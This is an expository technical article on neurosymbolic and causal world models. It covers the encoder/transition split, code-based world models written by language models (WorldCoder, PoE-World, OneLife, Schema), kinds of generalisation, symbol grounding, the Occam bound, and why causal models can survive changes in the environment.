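# Generalisation and perceptual grounding in neurosymbolic and causal world models

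## What is an inspectable world model, and what must it get right?

A world model predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current one and an action. An agent can use the model to try out a sequence of actions before carrying out any of them. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open platform for testing such models, traces the idea to control engineers of the 1960s and 1970s, who mostly wrote their equations or simulators by hand. Recent world models are usually neural networks trained on recorded data.

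A world model is inspectable when each of its parts has a stated meaning that a person can read and check. The parts may be lines of a program, variables in a causal model, logical rules, or terms in a physical equation. Neurosymbolic world models combine such parts with a neural network, which usually processes the images.

### The encoder and the transition rules

Call the observation o. It may be a camera image. The encoder, φ, turns it into a state, which is the description of the world that the model's rules operate on:

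s = φ(o)

The transition rules, f, compute the next state from the current state and an action a:

s′ = f(s, a)

Feeding s′ back into f with another action gives a prediction two steps ahead, and so on. Such a multi-step prediction is a rollout.

Maes and colleagues use the same division for neural models and call the second component a predictor. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) applies it to a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. In this example, φ maps the image to a list of entities (the blocks, the gripper, the goal region) with attributes such as position, colour and velocity. A further step adds relations, such as the red block leaning on the blue one, and the transition model takes the result as input.

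The division matters because a wrong prediction can come from either φ or f. If φ returns "open" for a shut door, even a flawless f will predict that a block passes through it.

### One room, four ways to write its rules

In a simple example, an agent pushes a block across a room. The room is a row of cells, with a wall and its door at cell 6. The state has three variables: the agent's cell, the block's cell, and whether the door is open. We consider the action of stepping right.

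**As code.** A programmatic world model has executable source code for its transition rules:

```python
DOOR = 6

def step(agent, block, door_open, action):
    if action != "right":
        return agent, block, door_open
    pushing = (agent + 1 == block)
    front = block + 1 if pushing else agent + 1
    if front == DOOR and not door_open:
        return agent, block, door_open   # shut door: nothing moves
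    new_block = block + 1 if pushing else block
    return agent + 1, new_block, door_open
```

If the agent is in cell 4, the block is in cell 5 and the door is shut, the function returns the state unchanged. If the door is open, it returns a state with the agent in cell 5 and the block in cell 6. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes systems in which a language model, rather than a person, writes the code. The code and its executor together then serve as the world model.

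**As a structural causal model.** Here each variable has a mechanism, a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. For the block, three lines are enough:

- push := 1 if the action is "right" and agent + 1 = block, otherwise 0
- stopped := 1 if block + 1 = 6 and door_open = 0, otherwise 0
- block′ := block + push × (1 − stopped) × grip

The noise term, grip, equals 1 on 95% of pushes and 0 on the rest, when the agent slips. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its mechanism, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. If the agent pushes a block in cell 5 against the shut door, the block always stays in cell 5. If an intervention sets door_open to 1, the three lines stay the same, and the same push moves the block to cell 6 with probability 0.95.

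**As a logical rule.**

right ∧ behind(agent, b) ∧ at(b, c) ∧ next(c, c′) ∧ passable(c′) → at′(b, c′)

Under this rule, if the agent steps right from directly behind block b and the cell to the right of b is passable, b moves into that cell. Every cell is passable except the door's cell while the door is shut. The left side of the rule gives the preconditions and the right side gives the effect. Li and colleagues list this format among the structured ways to represent a state and its changes. Because b and c stand for any block and any cell, the same rule covers a second block.

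**As an equation.** Cells are too coarse for friction, so let x be the block's position in metres and v its speed to the right. The agent pushes with force F, the block has mass m, and μ is the friction coefficient of the floor:

v′ = max(0, v + (F/m − μg)Δt),  x′ = x + v′Δt

Let m = 2 kg, F = 6 N and g = 9.8 m/s². On a smooth floor with μ = 0.2, the block accelerates at 3 − 1.96 = 1.04 m/s², and after a tenth of a second it moves at about 0.1 m/s. On a carpet with μ = 0.4, friction could cancel up to 3.92 m/s², more than the 3 m/s² the push supplies, so the block does not move.

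These forms mix freely. The program could call the equation for motion and keep its own line about the door.

### A neural model with the same two components

In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built a model with an encoder and a predictor but no named variables. The encoder, a vision transformer (a neural network for images) with about 5 million parameters, turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into a vector of 192 numbers. The predictor, with about 10 million parameters, computes the next vector from recent vectors and the action.

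Both components learn together from recordings of images and actions, without rewards or labels. The training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖predicted next vector − actual next vector‖² + λ × (distance of the vectors from a Gaussian spread)

Without the second term, an encoder could drive the first to zero by giving every image the same vector, and the model would be useless despite its perfect predictions.

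Together, two of the test environments closely resemble the room above. In Push-T, a dot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. In TwoRoom, a dot has to pass through the only door between two rooms. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as a vector and searches for actions whose predicted final vector is close to it. It reached the goal in 96% of 50 Push-T test trajectories, averaged over three training runs. Each goal was reachable within 25 steps, and the agent was allowed 50.

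The individual numbers in the 192-number vector have no stated meaning. To find out what the vector as a whole contains, Maes and colleagues trained probes, small models that try to predict a known physical quantity from it. On Push-T, a linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.986 for the block's position and 0.902 for its angle. In a 3D task with a cube, the correlation for rotation about the vertical axis was only 0.164, even with a non-linear probe. A high score means that the vector contains the information, but does not show that any single component represents position or that the predictor uses the information.

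The same paper measured surprise, the gap between what the model predicts and what then happens. Surprise rose significantly in all three environments when the experimenters teleported an object. When they changed an object's colour halfway through, the rise was smaller and not significant. However, planning tests with recoloured scenes suggest that colour affects the model more than this result implies.

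### Four kinds of unseen scenario

"Does it generalise?" is too vague a question to test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes it precise with a context, a set of parameters that stays fixed during an episode and differs between episodes. For a self-driving car, the context can change where episodes start (a new city), how the world responds to actions (a different road surface) or how the world looks to the agent (bad weather). *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes the same elements in its formal set-up, and gives gravity and friction as examples of what may change in how the world responds to actions.

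The survey also discusses systematicity, the recombination of known parts and rules. For example, an agent that can stack blocks might build a stack it has never built before. A new combination is technically a new state, but it has its own row because its parts and rules are all familiar.

| Unseen scenario | In the room | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New states | The block starts in a cell where no training run put it | f, and φ too if the input is an image |
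| New combinations | Training had red blocks in the open and blue blocks at the door; now a red block is at the door | f, and φ too if the input is an image |
| Changed rules | A carpet raises μ from 0.2 to 0.4 | f |
| Changed appearance | Someone repaints the floor | φ |

Experimenters can remove φ from the test by giving f the oracle state, which is the true state read directly from the simulator. New states and new combinations then test f alone. Repainting the floor tests nothing in this set-up because the state does not include paint. When a carpet changes the rules but looks just like the floor, no encoder can find the new μ in a single image.

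In a neural model, failures of φ and f are harder to separate. If the floor is repainted, φ produces a different vector, and f receives an input unlike any in its training data. The error then appears in f's prediction, even though it started in φ.

These failures can be large. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, the February version of the platform paper, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a frozen, pretrained image encoder. On Push-T, it reached 94% of goals taken from expert recordings but only 12% of goals taken from recordings of random actions. The scene looked the same and obeyed the same physics, so this is a failure on new states, though we cannot tell from these figures whether the error came from φ or f.

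In the May version of the platform paper, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% with no change in appearance to 22% with a new block colour, 12% with a new agent colour and 6% with a new background colour. None of these changes affects how pushing works, so the failures begin in φ. A larger agent or block also lowered success, to 22% and 20% respectively, but size changes where the two touch, so those cases test f as well.

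The 50.8% is well below the 94% that the same paper reports for LeWorldModel in its ordinary test, so colour does not account for all of the drop from 94%. The discrepancy is larger for DINO-WM. The February paper compares its 18% success with a recoloured agent to a baseline of 94%. The May paper repeats the 18% but gives a baseline of 20%, so only two percentage points could be due to colour.

### Why a readable name is not enough

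Naming a variable door_open does not guarantee that the model represents the door. The classic argument for this comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine based only on their shape. People can read meanings into the tokens, but those meanings are "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. Harnad compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols can get their meaning from something other than more symbols.

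The same is true of the program for the room. Only φ connects the variable door_open to a door, and if we renamed the variable q7 throughout, the program would return the same outputs.

Harnad proposed building symbols up from the senses. Learned detectors pick out the features that separate one category from another, names attach to the categories, and symbols that combine those names inherit their grounding. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could then identify a zebra at first sight from the description "horse & stripes". Harnad suggested neural networks as detectors, which is close to the encoder-and-rules design. But he warned that people who treat the connection to the world as a plug-in peripheral badly underestimate its difficulty. His behavioural test was whether the system could discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

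Researchers still disagree about what counts as successful grounding. In *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) contrast cognitivist accounts, which tie basic symbols to regularities in sensing and movement, with enactivist ones, which stress action, the body and its environment. They complain that the field has no consistent definition. For world models, a narrower definition is enough, and people can check whether a symbol meets it. A symbol is grounded when the value that φ gives it matches what its name means.

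That match can fail even when every training prediction is correct. Suppose that in all the training images a lamp is on exactly when the door is open. An encoder that responds to the lamp will then give door_open the correct value every time. This is a reasoning shortcut, an unintended assignment of meanings that still yields correct answers in training. If the lamp is off while the door is open, the model wrongly predicts that the door will stop the block.

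Or suppose φ and f are trained together. The encoder may output 1 for a shut door, and the learned rules may stop the block at 1. The two errors cancel in every state, old or new. Kori and Russo give a similar case with their coloured blocks. Two models store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots, and their predictions and decisions can be identical if the effects of the actions are swapped too. No amount of prediction data would expose the reversed label, but it would mislead a person who read the state.

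### Predicting, generalising and being grounded

A model predicts accurately if its error is low on data like its training data. It generalises if the error stays low in one of the four unseen scenarios, and anyone claiming that it generalises should say which. Checking its grounding requires comparing φ(o) with the true state, symbol by symbol.

The model with the reversed door label predicts accurately and generalises to new states, even though its symbol is wrong. The model that follows the lamp predicts accurately only as long as the lamp indicates whether the door is open. A model with a perfect encoder but no shut-door check in its program gets every symbol right, yet wrongly predicts that blocks can be pushed through shut doors.

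In real systems, too, accurate prediction or an accurate state does not guarantee good planning. In the May platform paper, Maes and colleagues compared prediction errors for successful and failed plans on Push-T, with 256 trajectories at each of four levels of unfamiliarity. The errors largely overlapped, so a low error gave little indication of whether a plan would work. On TwoRoom, a linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's vector with a correlation of 0.996, against 0.824 for DINO-WM, yet DINO-WM planned better. Maes and colleagues suggest that the learned dynamics or the planning procedure is at fault, since the vector clearly contained the position.

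## Why can a world model written as a program generalise from little data?

The short program for the room predicts what happens for every position of the agent and the block, including positions that nobody has recorded. One line of code covers pushing in both cell 3 and cell 4, whereas a neural network has to learn from examples that pushing works the same way in both. The hard part is finding the right program, and most recent systems use a language model to write it.

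Li and colleagues distinguish systems that write the world model as code from ones in which the language model itself predicts the next state. To train such a predictor, one project in their survey collected between 40,000 and 70,000 trajectories in each of five text environments. Systems that write code have used far less data, in one case 50 actions in a puzzle game, although the environments differ too much for an exact comparison.

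### Propose, run and repair

To learn the world model, a language model reads some recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and proposes a program. The computer runs the program on every recorded state and action and compares the output with the recorded next state. The language model then receives any mismatches and edits the code, and the cycle repeats until the program fits the whole record.

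Suppose the language model's proposed program for the room omits the line about the door. In one recorded transition, the agent is in cell 4, the block is in cell 5, and the door is shut. The agent tries to step right, but nothing moves. The program wrongly predicts that the block ends up in cell 6, so the language model can add a check for the door. The next run also covers all the earlier transitions, in case the repair has broken something that used to work.

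In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) built an agent around this loop, with GPT-4 writing the programs. The agent receives the state as a list of objects, each with a name, a position and other fields, such as whether a door is locked, so it never has to find objects in an image. When it has several faulty programs, WorldCoder tends to repair the one that explains the most data, but it also tries programs it has seldom revised.

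A small record usually fits many different programs. WorldCoder searches these for an optimistic one, in which a planner can find a way to the reward. If the plan fails in the real environment, the failure reveals a new mismatch between the program and the environment, which is used in the next repair.

The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After 50 actions, the agent had a readable model that also worked on levels with more boxes. The agent could not solve very hard levels, such as those with five or more boxes, a failure that Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner rather than the model. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, a method that asks the language model to reason before each action, solved only 15% of basic levels. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens and cost around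 $15, and the agent could then act without querying the language model again.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that Sokoban was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data, so they added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks one of them. The agent learned this rule too, which is evidence that the loop can learn an unfamiliar rule, although the rest of the game was still Sokoban. In the same year, *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) combined a similar use of feedback with a tree search over candidate programs.

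### Many small programs in place of one

Searching for one large program gets harder as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the model into hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. One expert might set the player's vertical velocity to −4 when the player touches a ladder. The model multiplies the experts' predictions together:

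p(next value | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that expert i assigns to a possible next value, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. The language model writes each expert as deterministic code. PoE-World converts the code's output into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little probability everywhere else. When an expert's condition does not hold, its distribution is uniform, so it has no effect on the result.

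To see the effect of the weights, take two experts for the room. Expert 1 predicts with probability 0.9 that a pushed block moves, and has weight 1. Expert 2 predicts with probability 0.9 that a block in front of a shut door stays put, and has weight 3. At the shut door, the product is

- stay: 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729
- move: 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009

Dividing by the sum gives a 98.8% probability that the block stays. If the door is open, expert 2 no longer applies and the block moves with probability 0.9.

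PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable. The code is fixed at this stage, so a standard gradient-based optimiser (L-BFGS) only has to fit one number per expert. A penalty keeps the weights small, and the system deletes any expert whose weight is below 0.01. This lets it discard a bad rule without rewriting the others. When new observations arrive, it writes more experts and fits the weights again.

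Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games. In Pong, the player hits a ball past an opponent, and in Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. The model received a list of objects with their categories, bounding boxes and velocities. The list came from OCAtari, a tool that extracts objects from the game's memory, which the researchers had to correct by hand for both games.

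For each game, the system started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and then took at most 3,000 further steps. The researchers also built an altered version of each game and gave the system no demonstration of it. Pong-Alt has three balls and three opponents, and Montezuma-Alt has more skulls and ladders in a new layout. The baselines included PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that learns which actions to take without a world model.

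| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma | Montezuma-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponents' points, so PoE-World's negative scores mean it lost both versions, though by less than the other agents given little data. PPO won comfortably after 20 million steps. But after moving to Pong-Alt, that trained PPO agent was still losing by almost 19 points after 100,000 more steps. PoE-World's scores on the two versions differed by little more than a point.

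In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means that the player got the key. This happened in five of nine planning attempts on the original level and four of nine on the altered one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues still report 100 in the table because they treated repeated planning runs as part of training.

On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly only 31% of the time on the original level and 43% on the altered one. It was more accurate on individual attributes of moving objects, at 76% and 83%, compared with 58% and 65% for WorldCoder. It also learned constraints that rule out impossible scenes. Without them, planning succeeded in only two of nine attempts on each level, even though the accuracy of one-step predictions hardly changed.

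Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, gave the small programs a stricter form. Their system, OneLife, uses rules called laws, each with a precondition and an effect. The law for making a stone pickaxe applies if the player chooses that action and has at least one piece of wood and one of stone. Its effect is to remove one of each and add a pickaxe. OneLife also multiplies weighted predictions, but for each attribute it includes only the laws that apply and predict that attribute. A transition changes only the weights of those laws.

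OneLife was tested on a version of Crafter, a survival game with randomly moving creatures. It received the complete game state as structured text. Its data came from a single episode without rewards or goals, in which a language model explored the game with only general information about what such games tend to include, such as resources to collect and hostile creatures.

Khan and colleagues then measured how often each model gave its highest probability to the true next state, out of 7 to 11 candidates, when all the others broke a rule of the game. OneLife did so 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's way of fitting weights, 13.0% with no fitting and 8.5% for a random model. The first three used the same exploration method and law-writing procedure, and differed only in whether and how the weights were fitted. WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, scored 0%.

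An 18.7% success rate is still low. The model did better as an aid to planning. Khan and colleagues compared two plans in each of three scenarios, and the model ranked the better plan first every time. Guessing would achieve this one time in eight. In one scenario, a fight with zombies, making a sword first earned a reward of 2.0 in the real game, while fighting at once earned 1.0. The model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, so it got the order right but badly underestimated the difference.

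### An agent that writes its own state

WorldCoder, PoE-World and OneLife all started from a ready-made state. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the language model build the state as well. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions, its agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of colours. The agent writes code that groups the coloured cells into objects, and it also writes the transition rules for those objects.

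Schema is a harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and environment. It replays the full history through the current program and reports every mismatch. The agent can search for a plan inside the program, and the harness carries it out one action at a time. If a prediction is wrong, the harness cancels the remaining actions and returns the mispredicted transition to the agent.

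The replay prevents a repair from undoing earlier learning. In one game, an agent without the replay tool changed its program to suit the current level. Its predictions on that level improved, but its agreement with the full history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

The benchmark scores agents by how many actions they need relative to people playing for the first time. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games with Schema and 58.7% in Claude Code, a general coding harness in which it could also run code and keep notes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema and 45.4% in Claude Code.

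Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. Replacing the executable program with a prose description reduced the score to 58.8%. Removing the check after each action, which quickly reveals when the rules are wrong, reduced it to 52.4%.

The advantage also depends on how much the language model reasons. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 19 of 21 public games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness.

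Of the four systems, Schema comes closest to working from raw input. But its colour grids have no noise, shadows or changes of viewpoint, so finding objects in them is much easier than finding objects in camera images.

### Rules for whole types of object

These programs generalise partly because their rules refer to types of object rather than particular objects. One expert in PoE-World loops over every player and every conveyor belt in the scene. If a player touches a belt and does nothing, the code sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1. The rule does not include the belt's position, so it applies to a belt in a new place without new data. OneLife's law for zombies similarly loops over all the zombies near the player and moves each one step closer.

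A program's size advantage over a lookup table grows with the number of objects. Suppose a room has 12 cells. With one agent, one block and a door that is open or closed, there are 12 × 11 × 2 = 264 states. A second block raises this to 12 × 11 × 10 × 2 = 2,640. The lookup table would then need ten times as many entries, while a program that loops over blocks would stay the same length.

However, data from one block cannot show what happens when the agent pushes one block into another. Both might move, or neither might. The altered Atari games largely avoid this problem. Piriyakulkij and colleagues made Pong-Alt by layering three separate Pong games with a shared player, so the balls presumably pass through one another. Pong-Alt therefore tests the model on more objects, but probably not on any new interaction between the balls.

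### Rules that work independently

Separate rules can also apply together in situations that never occurred in the data. If ten switches each control their own lamp, it takes at most 20 examples to see every switch in both positions, and ten small rules then cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If two switches jointly control a lamp, however, the data must show those two switches in combination.

Schema gives an example of a rule being reused long after it was learned. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms, the agent learned in one room that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, the agent entered a different ice maze. It added the new layout to the program, kept the rule for ice and planned a 38-action route to a gem. Every prediction along the route was correct.

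The ability to generalise from little data comes from separating the rules, and writing them in code does not guarantee that separation. WorldCoder and PoE-World both write Python, but their results on Montezuma's Revenge differed. WorldCoder produced a single program of fewer than 100 lines that let the player fly around the level. PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that a program can be one indivisible whole and that a neural network can have separate parts.

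### Short programs and the Occam bound

A short program that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck. The Occam bound makes this precise. Assume that m transitions are independent draws from one distribution, and that a program of L bits predicts all of them correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The error is the probability of a wrong prediction on a new transition from the same distribution.

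The proof starts with a single program. If its error exceeds ε, the probability that it gets all m transitions right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). This is tiny for one program, but a search considers many, so one could pass by chance. So we allow each program of L bits a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). If no program's code is the beginning of another's, the terms 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, and the total probability of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the bound.

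For L = 800, δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000:

(800 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 10,000 = 557.5 / 10,000 ≈ 5.6%

At 8 bits per character, 800 bits is 100 characters of code, and PoE-World's program for Montezuma's Revenge is far longer. If its 4,000 lines average 30 characters, L is 960,000 bits. With 1,000 transitions, the formula then gives an upper limit of about 665 on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The program also makes mistakes on its training data, so this version of the bound does not apply to it.

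L can be measured with any coding scheme fixed before seeing the data, not just by counting characters. We could give short codes to programs that a language model assigns high probability, and the rules of Sokoban might then take up very few bits. But 50 transitions guarantee an error below 10% only if L is less than 3 bits, enough to choose among about seven programs. On this account, most of the information in WorldCoder's model came from GPT-4's prior knowledge, and the 50 actions mainly helped it choose between a few plausible models. The transitions were also not independent draws, since each state follows from the one before.

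In practice, any preference for short programs comes mostly from the language model. Neither WorldCoder's learning objective nor Schema's replay check penalises length, but Schema's programs still stayed fairly compact. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, the agent's program had 2,012 lines, compared with 6,133 for a version that kept notes in prose. The program also explained more recorded transitions per line as the run went on.

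### The wall that nobody reached

The bound covers new transitions only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the room has a wall at cell 12 and the door is open. Someone records 10,000 steps to the right, but the agent never gets further than cell 10. Here are two programs for the agent's next position:

```python
def program_a(agent):
    return agent + 1

def program_b(agent):
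    return min(agent + 1, 11)
```

Programs A and B agree on all 10,000 transitions in the record but differ in cell 11, where A predicts that the agent will walk into the wall and B predicts that it will stay where it is. The Occam bound holds for both, because neither makes any errors on the kind of data in the record. If every test starts in cell 11, program A is wrong every time.

Program A is also shorter, so preferring short programs would lead to the wrong choice here. In a room without the wall, program B would be wrong instead, and the data don't determine which program is right. A language model trained on many grid games might well add the wall, but the correct prediction would then come from its prior knowledge.

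The agent can also explore to find out which program is correct. If its goal lies beyond cell 11, WorldCoder's optimism favours program A, because the goal is unreachable under program B. The agent then walks to the wall and fails to pass it, and this transition rules out program A.

Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach its goal. D is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which, for each transition, some model under consideration gets that one wrong and all the others right. With D = 20 and K = 30, the limit is 620 actions.

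The proof assumes a perfect planner and a set of candidate programs that includes the true rules. The set must also be fairly small for the guarantee to be useful. Unrestricted Python programs can include a special case for every state-action pair, which makes K at least as large as the number of pairs, and the guarantee is then no better than trying every action in every state.

Schema's experiments include a real case of the same problem. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player refuels at stations that work only once. An agent without the check after each action assumed that it could reuse them. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. The data it had collected before using a station twice was consistent with both single-use and reusable stations.

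In small environments, researchers can measure such errors directly. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) includes a block-stacking task with 105,840 reachable states and four actions. Researchers can compare a learned program with the true environment on all 423,360 state-action pairs, including any missing from the training data.

To extrapolate correctly, a learner must be able to express the true rule and must prefer it to other rules that fit the data. A language model's prior knowledge can supply this preference, or a well-chosen experiment can eliminate the alternatives. Neither helps if the true rule depends on something the program cannot represent.

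## Why should a causal model survive a change in the environment?

The Occam bound gives no guarantee once someone lays a carpet or changes a lock, because the new data come from a different distribution. The argument for causal models assumes that such a change usually alters only a few of the environment's mechanisms. A model that stores the mechanisms separately would then need few corrections. We assume for now that we know the right variables, such as positions and door states. Recovering them from images is a separate problem.

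### Independent mechanisms

A causal model splits the joint distribution of its variables into one factor per variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes, so each factor describes one mechanism. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses this product to define when such a model is causal. Setting a variable deletes its factor from the product, and changing the variable's mechanism replaces the factor. All the other factors stay the same in both cases. In the room with the block, adding a carpet changes the mechanism for the block's speed but not the mechanism for the door.

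"Independent" describes the mechanisms; the variables can still depend on one another. For example, the block's position depends on the agent's, but friction can change without changing how the door works.

This is an assumption about the environment, and it can fail. Richens and Everitt note that assuming independent mechanisms is equivalent to assuming that no agents took part in generating the data. If a person notices the carpet and starts pushing harder, the carpet has changed two mechanisms, how the block slides and how the person pushes.

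### Predicting from causes and from effects

Let X1 be the strength of a push, Y the distance the block slides, and X2 a sensor's reading of that distance. We measure each as a deviation from its average, and all the noise is Gaussian:

- X1 has variance 1
- Y = 2·X1 + N, where N has variance 1
- X2 = Y + M, where M has variance 0.25

The causal predictor estimates Y from its cause alone, as 2·X1. Its error is N, so its mean squared error is 1.

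The sensor provides a second estimate of Y, with error variance 0.25. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by one over its error variance, which gives weights of 1 and 4:

Ŷ = (1 × 2·X1 + 4 × X2) / 5 = 0.4·X1 + 0.8·X2

Substituting the equations for Y and X2 gives Y − Ŷ = 0.2·N − 0.8·M. The mean squared error is therefore 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2.

Now suppose the sensor deteriorates and the variance of M rises from 0.25 to 4. The two-input predictor's error becomes 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6. The causal predictor does not use the sensor, so its error stays at 1.

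Other changes have different effects:

| Change after training | Error using X1 and X2 | Error using X1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 |
| Pushes vary more (variance of X1 rises to 4) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Sensor noise rises to variance 4 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Sensor breaks and always reads 0 | 3.56 | 1 |
| A carpet halves the effect of a push (Y = X1 + N) | 0.24 | 2 |

Of these changes, only the carpet affects the causal predictor, because it alters the mechanism for Y itself. The two-input predictor does much better there because the sensor still measures how far the block went. Predicting from causes alone is therefore safe only while the target's mechanism stays the same.

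A full causal model has a further advantage over both predictors. If we know that the sensor's noise variance is now 4, we can put that value into the model and recompute the weights without new data on pushes and distances. The result is 1.6·X1 + 0.2·X2, with an error of 0.8.

A model with the arrows reversed would need more corrections, because one fault in the sensor changes both the distribution of X2 and the rule for inferring Y from it. To infer Y from X2 alone, we would multiply the reading by 5/5.25 = 0.95 before the sensor deteriorates and by 5/9 = 0.56 afterwards.

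### The price in training

During training, the causal predictor's error is five times that of the two-input predictor. Anyone who compares their errors on held-out data from the same environment will pick the two-input predictor, which is the right choice if the environment doesn't change.

The change also has to be large for the causal predictor to do better. The two predictors have equal errors when the sensor's noise variance is 1.5, six times its original value of 0.25. If the variance either stays at 0.25 or jumps to 4, the causal predictor has the lower average error only if the jump happens in more than a third of cases.

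World models predict forward in time, so their inputs seldom include a measurement of the outcome. But a similar trade-off arises when the state omits a cause. Suppose the state does not include friction, but most carpets in the training data are red. Colour then helps to predict how far the block slides, but relying on it causes errors when the carpet is grey.

### What a robust agent must have learned

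Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes well with many such changes must have a causal model, in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions.

In this set-up, an agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best possible policy. Local interventions change a variable in the environment by a fixed rule that does not refer to the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. A mixture applies different interventions with given probabilities. The agent receives a description of the change but is not retrained.

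Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. Then, for almost all environments that meet two conditions described below, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all variables that influence the utility. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ. If δ is zero, the graph and the probabilities are exact; otherwise, the graph may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

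The proof relies on finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified example, an agent bets on whether a block will move when someone pushes it towards a door, and earns 1 if the bet is correct. It sees neither the door nor the block. When the door is open, a push moves the block with probability 0.95. We open the door and, with probability q, also hold the block still. The block then moves with probability (1 − q) × 0.95, so an optimal agent bets on movement until q reaches 0.474, where that probability falls to 0.5. An observer who sees the bet change at 0.474 can recover the 0.95 by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.474). We then shut the door and, with probability q, move the block by hand. The bet now changes at q = 0.5, which implies that a push never moves the block when the door is shut. The two probabilities differ, so the door affects whether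 the block moves.

The first condition is that the best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore it. The second is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. Classifying images meets the second condition, but pushing a block to a target does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like block pushing. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and never its average, the best decision might never depend on that variable.

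Robustness to every mixture is also a very strong requirement, because it includes interventions on variables that the agent cannot observe. An agent that is robust to fewer changes might reveal only part of the causal model.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that generalise across tasks rather than across changed environments. It also proves that an optimal agent concerned only with immediate outcomes does not need to learn the transition probabilities.

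### Why the theorem does not solve learning

The theorem applies to agents that are already robust and does not show how to train one. These agents' policies contain information equivalent to a causal model, but not necessarily in separate or readable parts. Richens and Everitt also stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one.

In the sensor example, the data fit the chain from push (X1) to distance (Y) to sensor reading (X2). They fit the reversed chain equally well, with Y caused by X2 and X1 = 0.4·Y plus noise of variance 0.2, and X2 would then be the safe input. We could not determine which input to keep from any amount of passively recorded data, but we could with an intervention. Moving the block by hand changes the sensor reading but not the strength of the push.

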